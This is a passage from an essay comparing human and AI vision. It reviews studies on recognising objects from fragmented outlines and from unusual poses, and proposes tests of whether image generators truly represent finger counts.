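Evidence on the effect of training data is much better for recognition models. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognise an object from only scattered pieces of its outline, as people can with a pan drawn in broken lines.

They used 48 everyday objects from 12 categories. In some pictures, they replaced the object's outline with short line segments that pointed along it, and in others with dots, which had no direction. Each picture contained between 12 and 100 per cent of the segments or dots that would fit. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then chose a category.

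People were right about half the time with only 35 per cent of the pieces, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy rose with the number of pieces roughly as

accuracy = 0.29 × ln(percentage of pieces) - 0.51

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the pieces therefore added 0.29 × ln(2), or about 20 percentage points. For models that used their ordinary labels, the corresponding slope was 0.04, which gives about 3 points per doubling, and most of them did little better than guessing. Other models had help from a simple classifier trained on 120 pictures of fragmented objects. Their slope was 0.09, or about 6 points per doubling.

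Individual models differed widely from these averages. Across 1,038 models, performance correlated at 0.81 with the number of pictures in the training set, which accounts for about 66 per cent of the variation. Computation per picture correlated with performance at only 0.33, and the type of network mattered less than either. Models began to approach human performance after training on about 5 billion pictures. GPT-4o, which had no help from a classifier, was nearly as good as people.

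Another result suggests that the models had become more human-like, which better scores alone wouldn't show. People did better with line segments than with dots, because segments that point the same way are easier to join into an outline. Models did too, and the advantage was larger for those with more training data. When Lonnqvist and colleagues trained models to join fragments, the models' shape bias rose above that of models trained specifically to rely on shape. This fits the strong shape bias of the very large ViT-22B.

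The relation with training data is a correlation, and large collections differ from small ones in more than size. They probably contain more drawings and sketches, for example, which could make broken outlines more familiar to the models. Lonnqvist and colleagues reduced this problem by training 514 of the models themselves, but mostly on smaller collections. A model could also join an outline without representing the object's parts. It could recognise a hand from its broken outline, for instance, without representing how many fingers it has. The Configural Shape Score is meant to measure something closer to the representation of parts.

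### Objects in unusual poses

Some models have also caught up with people at recognising objects from odd angles. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* tested people and AI models on pictures of 51 computer-modelled objects, shown upright or rotated against a plain background. For each picture, they chose between two names. With unlimited time, people chose the correct name for 98.9 per cent of the rotated objects.

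Five recognition networks were almost perfect on upright objects, but the best of them got only 70.1 per cent of the rotated ones right, when guessing would get 50 per cent. If the network guessed whenever it failed to recognise an object, it recognised only about 40 per cent of the rotated objects. The researchers had chosen about half of the rotated pictures because they fooled another network, which made the test harder for networks in general. But on the other half, the best network got only 82 per cent right, while people were nearly perfect.

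GPT-4, Claude and SigLIP also did much worse on rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash didn't, and got 97.7 per cent right, so one model had practically closed this gap by 2024. The experiment doesn't show how. Gemini may represent objects in a way that depends less on viewpoint, or it may have trained on many more views of them.

People who saw the pictures only briefly did about as badly as the recognition networks on rotated objects, but failed on different pictures.

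### What a true fix and a hidden gap predict

If newer models have learned how objects are put together, they should handle unusual objects nearly as well as ordinary ones, without special help. If they have only improved on ordinary cases, their performance should drop when the usual answer is wrong. The table applies this test to the evidence.

| Test | A true fix predicts | A hidden gap predicts | Evidence favours |
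|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hands | Few errors | Few errors | Neither |
| Clarity and finger counts | Both improve together | Clarity improves alone | Hidden gap with most sampling methods, but not with the 1,000-step one |
| Drawing an unusual number of legs | About as easy as other unusual changes | Much harder | Hidden gap |
| Counting the legs of altered animals | Correct without help | Usual number given from habit | Hidden gap, but larger models can often count when prompted |
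| Scenes with altered laws | Small loss | Large loss | Hidden gap in open generators, partial fix in the best closed ones |
| Fragmented outlines | Human-like pattern as well as better scores | Better scores at most | True fix, with enough training data |
| Unusual poses | Little loss | Large loss | True fix in one model, hidden gap in the rest |

Some rows matter more than others. The evidence that the differences remain but are harder to see is strongest in tests involving numbers of parts, which are the most relevant to the six-fingered hand. But those tests used models that are no longer the best, or whose successors nobody seems to have tested in the same way. The strongest evidence that the differences are gone comes from tests of recognising whole objects, which a model can do without knowing how many parts they have.

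The results with worked examples don't fit either prediction well. A model that counts legs correctly after seeing a few examples was better at counting than its first answers suggested, so it differed from people partly in when it used that ability. Image generators might similarly draw five fingers by default even when they could draw six.

A direct test would be to prompt current generators for hands with three to seven fingers, in both common and rare poses, and have people count the fingers without seeing the prompts. A generator that drew six fingers as reliably as five couldn't be relying only on what hands usually look like. If it kept drawing five when asked for six, the lack of six-fingered hands in its ordinary pictures would be little evidence that it represents the number of fingers.
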